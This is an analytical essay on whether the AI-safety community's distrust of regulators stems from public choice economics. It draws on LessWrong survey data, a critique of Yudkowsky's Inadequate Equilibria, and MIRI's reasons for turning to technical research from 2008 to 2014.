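| Year | People taking part | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic | Another answer or none |
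|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% | 4% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 34% | 27% | 7% |
| 2012 | about 1,190 | 30% | 36% | 28% | 6% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 27% | 35% | 31% | 7% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 28% | 39% | 8% |
| 2022 | about 185 | 34% | 27% | 23% | 16% |
| 2023 | about 550 | 25% | 32% | 29% | 14% |

(The percentages for 2009, 2022 and 2023 leave out people who skipped the question.)

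Libertarians were never a majority, and after 2009 liberals and socialists together outnumbered them in each of these years. They were still far more common among respondents than in the general population. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 11 percent of Americans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant. The figure for men was 15 percent, which is the better comparison because 89 percent of the 2011 respondents were male.

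Some of the changes reflect differences in the survey's answer options. Between 2013 and 2014 the liberal share fell by seven percentage points and the socialist share rose by eight, but the 2014 survey had renamed the "socialist" option "social democratic". The two groups together made up about two-thirds of respondents in both years, so most likely people who favoured Swedish-style policies were more comfortable choosing the new label. By 2023 the survey offered 11 labels, including Green, anarchist and reactionary.

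The jump in libertarians in 2022 deserves little weight. *2022 Survey Results* counts 56 libertarians among 165 answers, and the organiser admits setting up the "Other" option incorrectly. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

### Persuaded or already convinced?

None of these samples was random. People chose to read the site and then to fill in a long questionnaire, and either choice can produce a libertarian majority or minority without anybody being persuaded. Suppose a blog has 1,000 readers, of whom 200 are libertarians, and nobody changes their views. If half the libertarians but only a quarter of the others are still reading a year later, 300 readers remain and the libertarian share has risen from a fifth to a third.

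The fall from 45 percent to 32 percent between 2009 and 2011 could also have happened without anyone changing their views, if the site attracted a less libertarian crowd as it grew. *2011 Survey Results* reports that 302 respondents had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days. If 45 percent of them were libertarians, they made up about 136 of that year's 352 libertarians, and only about 27 percent of the 788 newer members were libertarians.

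One reader looked for signs of influence in the 2011 survey data by combining three measures of attachment to LessWrong for 822 respondents: time in the community, how much of Yudkowsky's main series of posts they had read, and points awarded by other members. The more attached members were more often libertarian and less often socialist, but this was almost entirely due to length of membership. Neither reading Yudkowsky nor earning points made a significant difference. The reader guessed that the early members had come from Overcoming Bias, "a relatively libertarian blog", and that more non-Americans had joined since.

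This is fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky's posts did not turn people into libertarians. It is weaker evidence about Hanson, because long-standing members had also had more time to read him, and the analysis did not measure that.

The 2009 survey asked how much of each man's writing people had read. Long-standing members who had read a lot of both were more likely to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Alexander reported no such link with politics, but he had only 138 usable answers on that question. Labels like "liberal" and "socialist" also have no natural order, so an ordinary correlation could easily miss a connection.

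The other George Mason blogs seem to have sent few people to LessWrong. Of the 134 respondents in 2011 who named the blog that referred them, 6 came from Marginal Revolution, compared with 18 from Common Sense Atheism. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction brought in 196 respondents.

### Libertarians and people who doubt regulators

Political labels are a poor measure of what people think of regulators. Some of the best-known American attacks on captured agencies came from the left. In 1970 a group working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the Interstate Commerce Commission of serving the railways and truckers it oversaw, and in 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that helped end the regulation of air fares. Either man could have agreed with much of Stigler's article and still ticked "liberal" on a survey. Conversely, More's objection to coercion would apply even to an honest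 and competent agency.

LessWrong's answers on particular policies were also less libertarian than its reputation. In 2014, on a scale from 1 (should be lower) to 5 (should be higher), respondents gave average ratings of 3.14 for taxes and 3.21 for the minimum wage. Both are slightly above the midpoint, on the side of more government. Neither question measured trust in regulators, though, and a person could want higher taxes while expecting the FDA to approve drugs too slowly.

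Opinion among AI safety researchers is harder to determine. In July 2026, *Community polls on alignment controversies II* surveyed a panel of 15 alignment researchers, including Alexander, before opening the polls to everyone. It explained that people the organisers had spoken to had very different impressions of where the community stood.

An earlier survey deals more directly with oversight. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 proposals to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and other organisations, and 51 replied. Of those, 98 percent agreed that companies building AGI should let outsiders audit their models. This doesn't settle what the experts thought of regulators, since a person can want audits and still doubt that a government agency would do them well.

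### Answers that would point to the economists

If the economists changed people's minds, members who had the same politics when they joined should differ later according to how much Hanson or Caplan they had read. The best test would be to survey people when they joined and again two years later. The effect should be easiest to see among liberals and socialists, since a libertarian who distrusts regulators may have distrusted them before joining.

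The reasons people give for their scepticism would help too. A reader of public choice should be able to say which way a regulator will err and why, for example that she will approve drugs too slowly because she gets blamed for the bad ones. Someone relying on older libertarian sympathies would be more likely to say that government is coercive or too big. If prior sympathy explains the scepticism, people's doubts about regulators should follow the politics they arrived with, and extra reading should add little. A survey should also distinguish alignment researchers from other effective altruists, as AE Studio did when it questioned about 375 people from the two groups.

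The results so far better fit the explanation that members already sympathised with libertarianism, because libertarianism was associated with early membership and not with reading Yudkowsky. But the results come from a question about political labels, and the surveys did not track the same people over time.

In 2013 a second politics question allowed a wider range of labels, and 42 people, or 2.6 percent of respondents, called themselves futarchists. They must have got the word from the economist Robin Hanson, directly or at second hand. Futarchy would still need officials to carry out the policies chosen through prediction markets, so even these 42 may not have thought regulators were hopeless.

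## Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning about institutions in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November 2017. According to its preface, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, the book offers "a generalized notion of efficient markets" for guessing where society will fail at something most people want. Yudkowsky calls such failures civilizational inadequacy, meaning that people know about a problem and could solve it but don't. People debating AI strategy later disagreed about the idea, but most of the book is about medicine, science and money.

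### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky starts with the stock market, where he thinks people try hardest to be right. A share price is efficient, relative to a particular person, if she can't predict its average change. For example, she might think a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10 and a 20 percent chance of falling by $15. Her expected gain and expected loss are both $3, so she can't expect a profit.

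Unlike shares, houses can't be sold short, so their prices can stay too high even when investors know it. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale, 20,000 fools believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers expect a crash. If the houses were shares, the managers could sell them short by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back for less later, which would push the price down. Because they can't, the fools set the price, and the managers can't profit from knowing that it is too high. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable.

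Adequacy applies the same thinking to goods other than money. Part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken all the obvious opportunities to do so, and inadequate if any remain.

To explain how an opportunity could go unused, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who want citations and funders who want prestige. Nobody takes on a project that would save many lives but bring neither. If the researchers alone were at fault, one altruistic researcher could find a willing funder and do the work. But when both groups have other goals, an altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. Everyone in the system also competes so hard for citations and prestige that they have no time or money to spare for an outsider's better idea. Yudkowsky concludes that one person can seldom repair an inadequate system.

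An individual may still be able to do better for herself than the system does. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that a standard lightbox didn't relieve. He found no study of much brighter light, so he hung 130 bulbs in their home, an experiment he priced at about $600. He reports that most of her symptoms went away. This was one patient with no comparison group, and he didn't expect the treatment to work reliably for others.

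### Three sources of failure

The three sources of failure in *Inadequate Equilibria* are roughly selfishness, ignorance and bad coordination, any of which might keep a corroded bridge open. Yudkowsky's versions differ from these in ways that affect the remedy.

In the first, the people who make a decision don't gain from making it well. They need not have bad intentions. For example, a large study to confirm someone else's discovery benefits the public, but journals and universities give nearly all the credit to the discoverer, so few scientists run one.

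In the second, somebody knows better but can't make the decision-maker believe it. The standard example in economics is a used car. An honest seller wants $10,000 for a sound car, but buyers can't rule out a hidden fault and offer only $8,000. Some honest sellers withdraw, so faulty cars make up more of the market and offers fall again. Warnings have the same problem. An official who gets urgent advice from 500 people can't tell which of them is right, so an engineer's report would have saved the bridge only if the inspector had some reason to trust that engineer. Hanson's model of bans has a similar problem with the roles reversed, since the public can't check what the regulator says.

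Yudkowsky gives most weight to the third source, bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each person is doing the best he can, given what everyone else is doing. Suppose each user of a classified-ads site gets $100 a year from it, and would get $120 from a better site if everybody moved there. The first person to move would find no one to trade with and get nothing, so everyone stays. If they were all on the better site, they would stay there for the same reason. Hume's neighbours with the undrained meadow are worse placed, because each would be tempted to shirk even if the rest were digging. In Scott Alexander's example, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, people who hate Facebook stay on it because their friends are there.

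### The infants and the soybean oil

About a thousand American babies a year are born with short bowel syndrome. They can't absorb enough food, so hospitals feed them through a vein. For decades the fat in this feed came from soybean oil, and about two-thirds of the babies developed liver disease. Boston Children's Hospital tried Omegaven, a fish oil emulsion. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes, 4 of 42 infants with liver damage (10 percent) died or needed a liver transplant after switching to fish oil, compared with 18 of 49 (37 percent) who stayed on soybean oil.

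Yet according to Yudkowsky, in 2012 only the Boston hospital could provide the fish-oil feed, and selling it across state lines was illegal. By 2016 a doctor elsewhere could get it for a baby whose liver was already damaged, but only with an emergency permit. He explains the delay by asking what would have happened to each person who tried to end it.

| Who could have helped | How | What they could expect | Source of failure |
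|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Run a large trial | Little credit, and less time for work that earns tenure | Decision-maker doesn't gain |
| Journal editor | Demand that authors confirm their findings | The best papers go to rival journals | Bad equilibrium |
| Doctor | Use the unapproved feed | He loses his job, because a hospital that kept him could face a lawsuit | Decision-maker doesn't gain |
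| Hospital | Publish its death rates | Patients choose a rival that publishes nothing | Bad equilibrium |
| Campaigner | Raise the alarm | Strangers can't tell her warning from all the others | Nobody can check the claim |
| Politician | Propose changing the law | Journalists call it a blunder | Bad equilibrium |
| Voter | Back a minor candidate who agrees | He wastes his vote | Bad equilibrium |

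Nobody listed in the table wants a baby to die. Yudkowsky considers the simpler theory that parents don't care much about newborns, but rejects it because some parents drove for hours every month to collect the feed from Boston. He uses this example to warn against "false cynicism", since theories that blame bad motives also make predictions that somebody should check.

The table omits the FDA official because Yudkowsky never says what she would gain or lose by approving the feed. He blames the agency for delay and for the high cost of approval, then traces its faults to politicians and voters. Public choice is more useful here because it gives her a reason to delay, which is that she would be blamed more for approving a harmful product than for holding up a helpful one.

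The medical evidence is less clear than the book suggests. The figures seem to come from an open-label trial by Puder, Valim and colleagues, in which all 42 infants received fish oil. The soybean group was a separate set of patients, who may have differed in other ways. Yudkowsky blames the balance of omega-6 and omega-3 fats, but Wales and colleagues (2014) also list plant sterols and a lack of antioxidants as possible causes. More recent work supports his main point. Premkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Nutritional management of short bowel syndrome*, judge that newer emulsions can prevent and treat the disease. However, a 2025 review, *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, still describes liver damage as a significant risk of long-term intravenous feeding.

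The FDA approved the fish-oil emulsion in 2018. In his original account, Alexander described twenty years of preventable deaths. In *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story*, a reply to the journalist Kevin Drum, he cut this to between five and ten years and withdrew his claim that Boston had used a loophole. He maintained that the rest was substantially correct.

### The Bank of Japan

The book's other main example is a single committee, the one that sets policy at Japan's central bank. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky recalls writing that the bank was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend he calls John asked how someone who wasn't an economist could know this. Yudkowsky answered that he had read economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, and found the bank's critics convincing.

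Yudkowsky also had a reason to think the Bank of Japan could be wrong. Only its governors could correct its policy, and they got no bonus if the economy grew by a trillion dollars. Traders who understood the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it.

Yudkowsky's view was tested less than a month after his exchange with John. Shinzo Abe had become prime minister after campaigning for looser money, and the Bank of Japan, under its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky writes that the economy immediately grew by 2.3 percent in real terms, after a trend of falling output.

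Matthew Barnett checked this against official figures in 2023, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, and found that real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2 percent that year, but Barnett saw no clear break in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2 percent target until 2022, except for a brief jump in 2014 that he attributed to a sales tax. He concluded that events had not confirmed Yudkowsky's claim, but not that the bank had been wrong to print money.

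Yudkowsky's defenders replied that inflation stayed low because the bank did too little, so nobody had really tested his advice. That may be true, but if tight money had been wasting trillions, even a partial correction should have produced an obvious improvement. The book also presents the episode as a success, not as an untried idea. *Abenomics* (2014), by Joshua Hausman and Johannes Wieland, gives a more favourable estimate, that monetary policy may have added up to one percentage point to growth in 2013. One percent of Japan's output was then about $50 billion a year, so a gain of that size would take 20 years to add up to $1 trillion.

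The account of the governors' incentives is also incomplete. One reader of the chapter asked why the governors had resisted pressure from earlier governments if they had nothing at stake. Others suggested that they sincerely believed in austerity, or feared that a bank with too many bonds might need a bailout. The lack of a bonus can explain why a mistake lasts, but not why the governors made that mistake rather than the opposite one. By Yudkowsky's own account, the old policy ended under pressure from a politician who had put monetary policy in his election platform, so voters did better than Caplan would expect.

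### What the book owes to public choice

The book is firmer evidence of a link with George Mason than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. He mentions Hanson repeatedly and describes his habit of reasoning backwards from a failure to the motives behind it. If a firm doesn't use prediction markets, for example, Hanson infers that it can't care much about accurate forecasts. In footnotes, Yudkowsky credits Tabarrok on drug regulation and Caplan on education as a costly way to show off ability, though not on voters. He takes his views on Japan from Sumner, with support from Ben Bernanke, and credits Eugene Fama with the modern idea of an efficient market.

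The theoretical chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria* don't mention Buchanan, Tullock, Olson, Stigler or Niskanen. Yudkowsky nevertheless uses the terms "rent-seeking" and "regulatory capture", and he explains capture with a story about carpenters who persuade legislators to license their trade. This is Olson's argument about concentrated benefits. By 2017, then, Yudkowsky knew the standard theory well enough to retell it, though the book doesn't show when he learned it. At least some of his economics came from Hanson and his colleagues.

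Like public choice economists, Yudkowsky looks at incentives before intentions. Much of the book is a conversation between a visitor from a better world, a naive student called Simplicio and a "conventional cynical economist". Simplicio repeatedly blames villains and fools, and the economist explains that each person is responding sensibly to everyone else.

Yudkowsky's main addition to public choice is a kind of failure that need not benefit anyone. Niskanen's bureau chief gets her budget and Stigler's oil refiners get their quotas, but every user of the worse website would be better off if they all moved to the other one. Because these users are waiting for each other, they need a different remedy, one that lets them move together, such as a pledge that binds each person only once enough others have signed. Yudkowsky notes that Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, already works this way,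 but that people use it mainly to fund video games.

*Inadequate Equilibria* does not discuss budgets or officials' careers, and it says little about lobbying beyond the example of the carpenters. It says more about elections, mostly as another bad equilibrium, in which people vote for one of two candidates they dislike because a vote for anyone else achieves nothing.

A more serious gap is that Yudkowsky offers no feasible alternative. His visitor judges real hospitals against an imaginary civilisation where everything works, which invites the complaint Buchanan made about idealised governments. Yudkowsky's economist concedes that "There doesn't have to be a better way", but if there isn't one, there is no government failure by the usual standard of public choice.

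### Universities, firms and hospitals

Most of the book's examples have little to do with government. Scientists send their best work to famous journals because universities reward them for it, and universities rely on those journals because the best work appears there. Publishers such as Elsevier can therefore charge high prices for papers that they don't pay academics to write or review. Employers and students keep expensive colleges famous in much the same way.

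Private investors can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose they come to believe that successful founders have red hair. A startup needs several rounds of funding, so an early investor who rejects this belief still has to consider whether later investors hold it. If they do, a company with a blond founder will run out of money however good its product is, and the early investor is right to turn it down. The bias can persist even when hardly any investors hold the belief, as long as they all think the others do.

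Government may have helped to reduce hospital infections. Infections from tubes in large veins once killed about 60,000 Americans a year. Staff could halve that number by following a five-item checklist that included washing their hands, but hospitals were slow to adopt it. By 2015 these infections had fallen by 43 percent, and *Inadequate Equilibria* credits Carl Shulman, in a footnote, with pointing out that the Affordable Care Act had tied federal payments to reducing them. It also notes that anaesthetists cut their patients' death rates dramatically after their professional society issued safety standards, which they followed partly for fear of lawsuits.

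The theory therefore favours only markets in which many people can enter, see quickly whether they were right, and profit from correcting a mistake. Few markets outside finance meet all of these conditions. Yudkowsky suggests, through his economist, that Singapore may be the best-governed country in the world, though its government is not small by libertarian standards. When he applied the theory to his own institute, he wanted to escape the incentives of universities. He said that living on individual donations freed its researchers from the need to publish constantly.

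### The charge of arrogance

Alexander, in *Book Review* (2017), called the book "a self-conscious defense of the author’s own arrogance". Yudkowsky spends much of it attacking what he calls modest epistemology, the habit of dropping a conclusion because most people who disagree with experts are wrong. Alexander describes this as a dispute between the inside view, weighing the evidence oneself, and the outside view, asking how often people in the same position turn out to be right. The problem with the inside view is that someone who treats cancer with herbs also thinks he has weighed the evidence.

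Yudkowsky replies that it is much easier to pick the right expert than to become one, just as it is easier to bet on a long-distance runner than to win the race. He also advises checking each case rather than following a general rule, and gives two examples. He once feared that a girlfriend had brain damage when she was having her first migraine. But he cured his dandruff with an antifungal shampoo he found online, after a dermatologist had given him a cream that didn't work. He admits to bad mistakes elsewhere, including his support for a popular theory of obesity and a lost bet with John about AI progress.

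Successes like the one he claimed in Japan are also hard to interpret. A reader of the first chapter imagined a critic who proposes 50 policies, of which governments adopt 10 and 8 succeed. The critic would look very good, but governments probably chose the proposals that experts already liked, and 30 of the others may have been terrible. Yudkowsky raises a similar objection, noting that governments are likely to adopt only his most mainstream ideas. He answers that the Bank of Japan still got it wrong for years while eminent economists were telling it that it was wrong.

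Readers also risk finding bad incentives everywhere. Suppose 95 percent of failing institutions have a decision-maker who doesn't gain from good results, but so do 90 percent of institutions that work well. Finding such a person should then raise a reader's estimate that an institution is failing only from 50 to about 51 percent. Yudkowsky warns against this mistake too, and says that finding one thing to mock doesn't prove inadequacy. But he doesn't say how many broken incentives would be enough.

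Reviewers differed on how far they agreed with Yudkowsky. Peter McCluskey, who had written for Overcoming Bias from its first month, said in his review, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), that the book hadn't convinced him that modesty is generally harmful. He suspected that both modesty and arrogance do most damage in unfamiliar tasks such as planning a startup. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more favourable in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He agreed that contrarians have a better chance where experts can't act on what they know, and cited the Bank of Japan as an actual example. Barnett's correction came more than five years later and used publicly available official output figures.

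## Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose technical work, 2008 to 2014

Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria* in 2017, four years after his institute decided to concentrate on mathematics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until early 2013, kept an unusually full record of its reasons, including papers, blog posts and the transcript of a long argument with three critics. Readers can use this record to check how often the institute's leaders gave officials' self-interest as a reason to avoid policy work.

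### Everyone, most people or a few

The earliest detailed account is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2008) wrote for a collection on global catastrophes. He sorted strategies for reducing the risk by how many people had to cooperate. A unanimous strategy, such as persuading every laboratory on Earth to give up AI, fails if even one small group refuses to take part. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a group, such as a country's legislators. A local strategy, such as building one safe AI, needs only a few people with enough talent and money for the task.

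Yudkowsky thought strategies that required everyone's cooperation were impossible. Those that required a majority could work, but they took decades and enormous effort, and he warned that the movements in history books are the few that succeeded. He wrote that raising $100 million was also hard, but "vastly easier" than bringing about global political change.

He treated legislation as a majoritarian strategy. A law could, for example, require researchers to report publicly how they planned to keep their AIs safe, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Such laws wouldn't prevent every mistake, but he thought they might be enough if somebody knew how to build a safe AI and no single unsafe one could cause a global catastrophe.

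Suppose 100 laboratories each have an independent 99 percent chance of obeying the law. On average, one will break it. If that laboratory can do only local damage, the law has worked well. But if a single unsafe AI could kill everyone, all 100 must obey, and the chance that they all do is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

Yudkowsky expected something like the second case. He thought AI would probably improve in sharp jumps, so the first system past some threshold would determine what happened to everyone else. A small team could then protect the world by building a safe AI before anyone built one carelessly, but the team would have to succeed on its first attempt. He added that if the jumps never came, researchers could switch to making most AIs safe, and their earlier technical work would still be useful.

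This argument doesn't depend on public choice, because an honest legislature would face the same odds as a corrupt one. It is also a weaker argument against policy than it looks. A law that left only 10 laboratories able to build advanced AI would raise the chance that all of them obeyed to 90 percent, and a law that slowed careless laboratories would give a careful team more time. Yudkowsky accepted that people could speed up or slow down technologies to some extent, but he classed slowing a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian strategy.

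He did complain about regulators in a passage on making people smarter before anyone builds AI, where he feared that "regulatory agencies will not approve human experiments". Officials' fear of blame would explain such a refusal, but he gave no reason for it. He was arguing for AI research over human enhancement, not against advising governments.

Two years later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) considered a global treaty to restrict AI. They thought it would be hard to enforce, because whoever developed AI stood to gain great benefits and a competitive advantage, and gave this as the reason for the institute's technical approach. They also recommended better institutions. They drew on Hanson for ideas about improving public decisions, citing him on ways to collect expert opinion, and cited a 2009 paper by Shulman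 on arms control in a passage about avoiding a race that the least careful competitor might win.

### The change of 2013

By early 2013 the institute had given up two of its main activities. It had passed its rationality courses to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and Singularity University had acquired its annual conference. In April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would also put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that would keep its good intentions as it improved itself. The staff had spent dozens of hours on the decision and consulted more than 20 outside advisers.

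The announcement lists the institute's earlier activities as research, rationality training and the conference, but not lobbying. MIRI had done hardly any policy work before 2013, so it was not abandoning such work that year.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that academics responded much faster to mathematics than to philosophy or forecasting. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on the institute's first mathematical draft within hours.

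Yudkowsky added in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (May 2013) that the institute worried less about bad people building AI than about nobody knowing how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable goals. Stopping the bad people would therefore leave the main problem unsolved. This is a good reason to do the research first, since a law can't require a safe design that no one has invented, though it could forbid unsafe designs in the meantime.

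The institute also kept working on strategy. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, extra teams can make disaster more likely, and so can better information about rivals' progress, which would matter to anyone drafting a treaty. The same list includes a paper by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, then a research associate at the institute, who wanted universities and other research organisations to set up review boards for AGI projects.

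Muehlhauser, the director who led the move to technical work, told a critic on LessWrong that most of the institute's publications were still about strategy. He also thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, so he had little faith in the local strategy that Yudkowsky had preferred in 2008.

### Would the world's elites cope?

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, a 2013 LessWrong post, Muehlhauser asked whether political and business leaders would handle human-level AI well without the special efforts that people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. He had several reasons to worry. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many people who had once expected AI soon had not taken its safety very seriously. Leaders had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate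 change and the Iraq War. AI might also arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

He then set out an argument for hope, crediting its structure to Shulman but noting that Shulman didn't necessarily endorse the details. He argued that AI will probably give visible warning, because progress in fields such as vision, speech and games has mostly been smooth. Leaders who see the warning are then likely to act, as they did about asteroids. Their precautions will be good enough, he argued, because they can find the best experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, and early AIs may help with the research.

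Muehlhauser wasn't much comforted. He put the chance of AI arriving without visible warning at more than 10 percent, and he thought that leaders often ignored warnings and that their precautions would probably be insufficient. Success requires a visible warning, leaders who heed it, and sufficient precautions. With a 90 percent chance of the first and an invented 70 percent for each of the other two, the chance of success is only 44 percent.

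The argument assumes that leaders would act out of selfishness, because a dangerous AI would kill them and their families, whereas climate change mostly harms other people. One reader objected that the incentives were just as bad as for climate change, because whoever takes precautions bears the burden alone while everyone shares the danger.

Suppose an official could cut the chance of a fatal disaster by 1 in 10,000, at a cost of $50,000 to her career. If she values her life at $10 million, the reduction is worth only $1,000 to her, so she does nothing. For 300 million people who value their lives as highly, it is worth $300 billion in total. This is Olson's reasoning applied to officials, and it seems a sound reply to the argument for hope. But a commenter made this reply, and Muehlhauser's own list of worries doesn't include it.

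### Crises, plagues and missiles

Muehlhauser had asked readers for historical cases, and the institute asked Jonah Sinick to study some of them. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarises the first results. Sinick and Muehlhauser chose six features that would make a case informative about AGI: the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it when it arrives, dealing with it may require global coordination, it may also require years of careful preparation, policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem, and the stakes are global.

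Climate change did poorly on this test because the harm falls mainly on poor people in poor countries. Smallpox had been killing people for thousands of years before the eradication campaign, and rich countries could expect to save money on vaccination, which cost the United States about $100 million in 1968. Damage from solar storms was too small to compare. The response to ozone-depleting chemicals looked like a possible success, but Sinick had read only part of one book about it.

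The financial crisis was the closest match among the cases Sinick had examined in any detail. It hurt most businesses and many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it. He relied on a history by the former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder, and blamed overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters. Senior officials had ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, the head of the agency that regulated futures trading, and some risks had gone unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would manage AI well.

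He also looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis, in which leaders had the strongest personal reasons to avoid nuclear war and still made many poor decisions. If that is right, it suggests the problem was their judgement more than their motives. He warned readers not to take this guess too seriously, and the institute drew no confident conclusions from any of the cases.

Blinder lists lax regulation and pay that rewarded bankers for taking huge risks among the causes of the financial crisis. A public choice economist would have asked other questions, such as whether the banks had captured their regulators. Sinick noted the bonuses but did not pursue the point. He and Muehlhauser had begun by assuming that policy-makers would have good selfish reasons to deal with AI.

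Through the inquiry, MIRI wanted to find out how much effort AI risk deserved compared with other problems. If governments were likely to fail, that was a reason to work harder on AI, but not a reason to choose mathematics over advising ministers. The results appeared in September 2013, five months after the institute had announced its choice of technical work.

Muehlhauser kept collecting evidence from audiobooks and posted extracts beneath his original question. One of the books was Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, which he rated "worthwhile if you care about the subject matter". At least one leader of the institute had therefore listened to Caplan's main work. But his list covers books he had heard since September 2013, too late to have affected the decision in April unless he already knew the argument.

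### The conversation of October 2013

According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three members of the effective altruism community on 27 October 2013. The three were Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky says that the three often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was.

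Yudkowsky answered that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". He didn't expect this to change, so the institute's mission was to do the job itself. His answer is an early version of the idea behind *Inadequate Equilibria*, without the book's explanation of why societies fail.

Muehlhauser said his reasons were more varied. He thought nobody else would start the technical work. Some strategic questions, such as how close a slightly flawed Friendly AI would be to a terrible one, required trying to design such systems. Technical problems also attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and he hoped that some of them would then think about strategy too. Academics took technical research more seriously. CFAR, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also taken over the training, strategy and community-building that had occupied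 MIRI for most of its history.

Most of the conversation is about how to build an AI safely. Yudkowsky thought its designers had to plan for safety from the beginning, while the critics expected to learn a great deal by testing less powerful systems first. Steinhardt pointed out that if AI developers were willing to build safety in from the start, researchers would have less technical work to do but much more outreach. Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and wanted MIRI to win over academics who worked on AI. The critics' main alternative was therefore to expand the research field rather than to seek legislation.

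Governments come up only briefly, mostly towards the end. Karnofsky raised them first, saying that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often with a government in control of it. Yudkowsky replied that if the National Security Agency turned out to have a secret Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would have been wrong to think that nobody was working on the problem. He described that belief as an observation and said he had no deeper theory to defend. He said later that he was neutral about the causes of civilizational incompetence and didn't "pretend to have exact theories of how it works".

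He then turned to Leo Szilard, the physicist who in 1939 helped get a letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Roosevelt paid attention, and Yudkowsky thought this "totally wouldn't happen nowadays". Amodei answered that the geneticist George Church had recently persuaded President Obama to spend $100 million on research. The 1939 example is also less impressive than it sounds. Muehlhauser's extracts include an account of the meeting that followed, at which the physicists asked for a little money and got $6,000 after a tirade from the Army's representative.

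Yudkowsky's main complaint was that officials wouldn't understand. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to explain: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought the government could understand the dangers up to engineered viruses, but not nanotechnology, and that AI was "just beyond them". Amodei objected that NASA took asteroids seriously and that DARPA had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Karnofsky thought powerful people would readily support caution once they heard that a technology had military implications. Yudkowsky conceded that a few officials might understand biological risks, perhaps "just one person on a committee".

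Amodei's examples show that agencies can respond to technical dangers, but, as Yudkowsky argued, both dangers are easier to explain than AI. Neither side mentioned officials who understood a danger and ignored it for the sake of their careers, or discussed agencies' budgets or ties to industry.

Yudkowsky also suspected that well-known AI researchers could get $100 million from politicians by promising to fight terrorists, but he doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to them. If he was right, a successful appeal to politicians might speed up AI research that was not aimed at Friendly AI.

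### Twenty-two stated reasons

The following year MIRI reviewed its new direction and called it a success. The Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the new Future of Life Institute were doing well at public outreach, partly because of their university connections and impressive advisers. AI researchers who heard them were starting to ask what they could work on, and MIRI wanted to have an answer ready.

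The table sorts the reasons given in all these texts, including general doubts about how leaders would cope. "Comparative advantage" covers any claim that the institute would gain more from technical work than from something else. Some reasons are based on bad coordination, and others are claims that institutions fail, with no cause given.

| Type of reason | Who | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
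| Official self-interest | Nobody | – | None given |
| Official ignorance | Muehlhauser | 2013 | Otherwise smart people say unreasonable things about AI safety |
| Official ignorance | Sinick | September 2013 | Powerful people are overconfident and neglect unlikely disasters |
| Official ignorance | Yudkowsky | October 2013 | The government can't understand AI |
| Timing | Yudkowsky | 2008 | A political movement takes decades |
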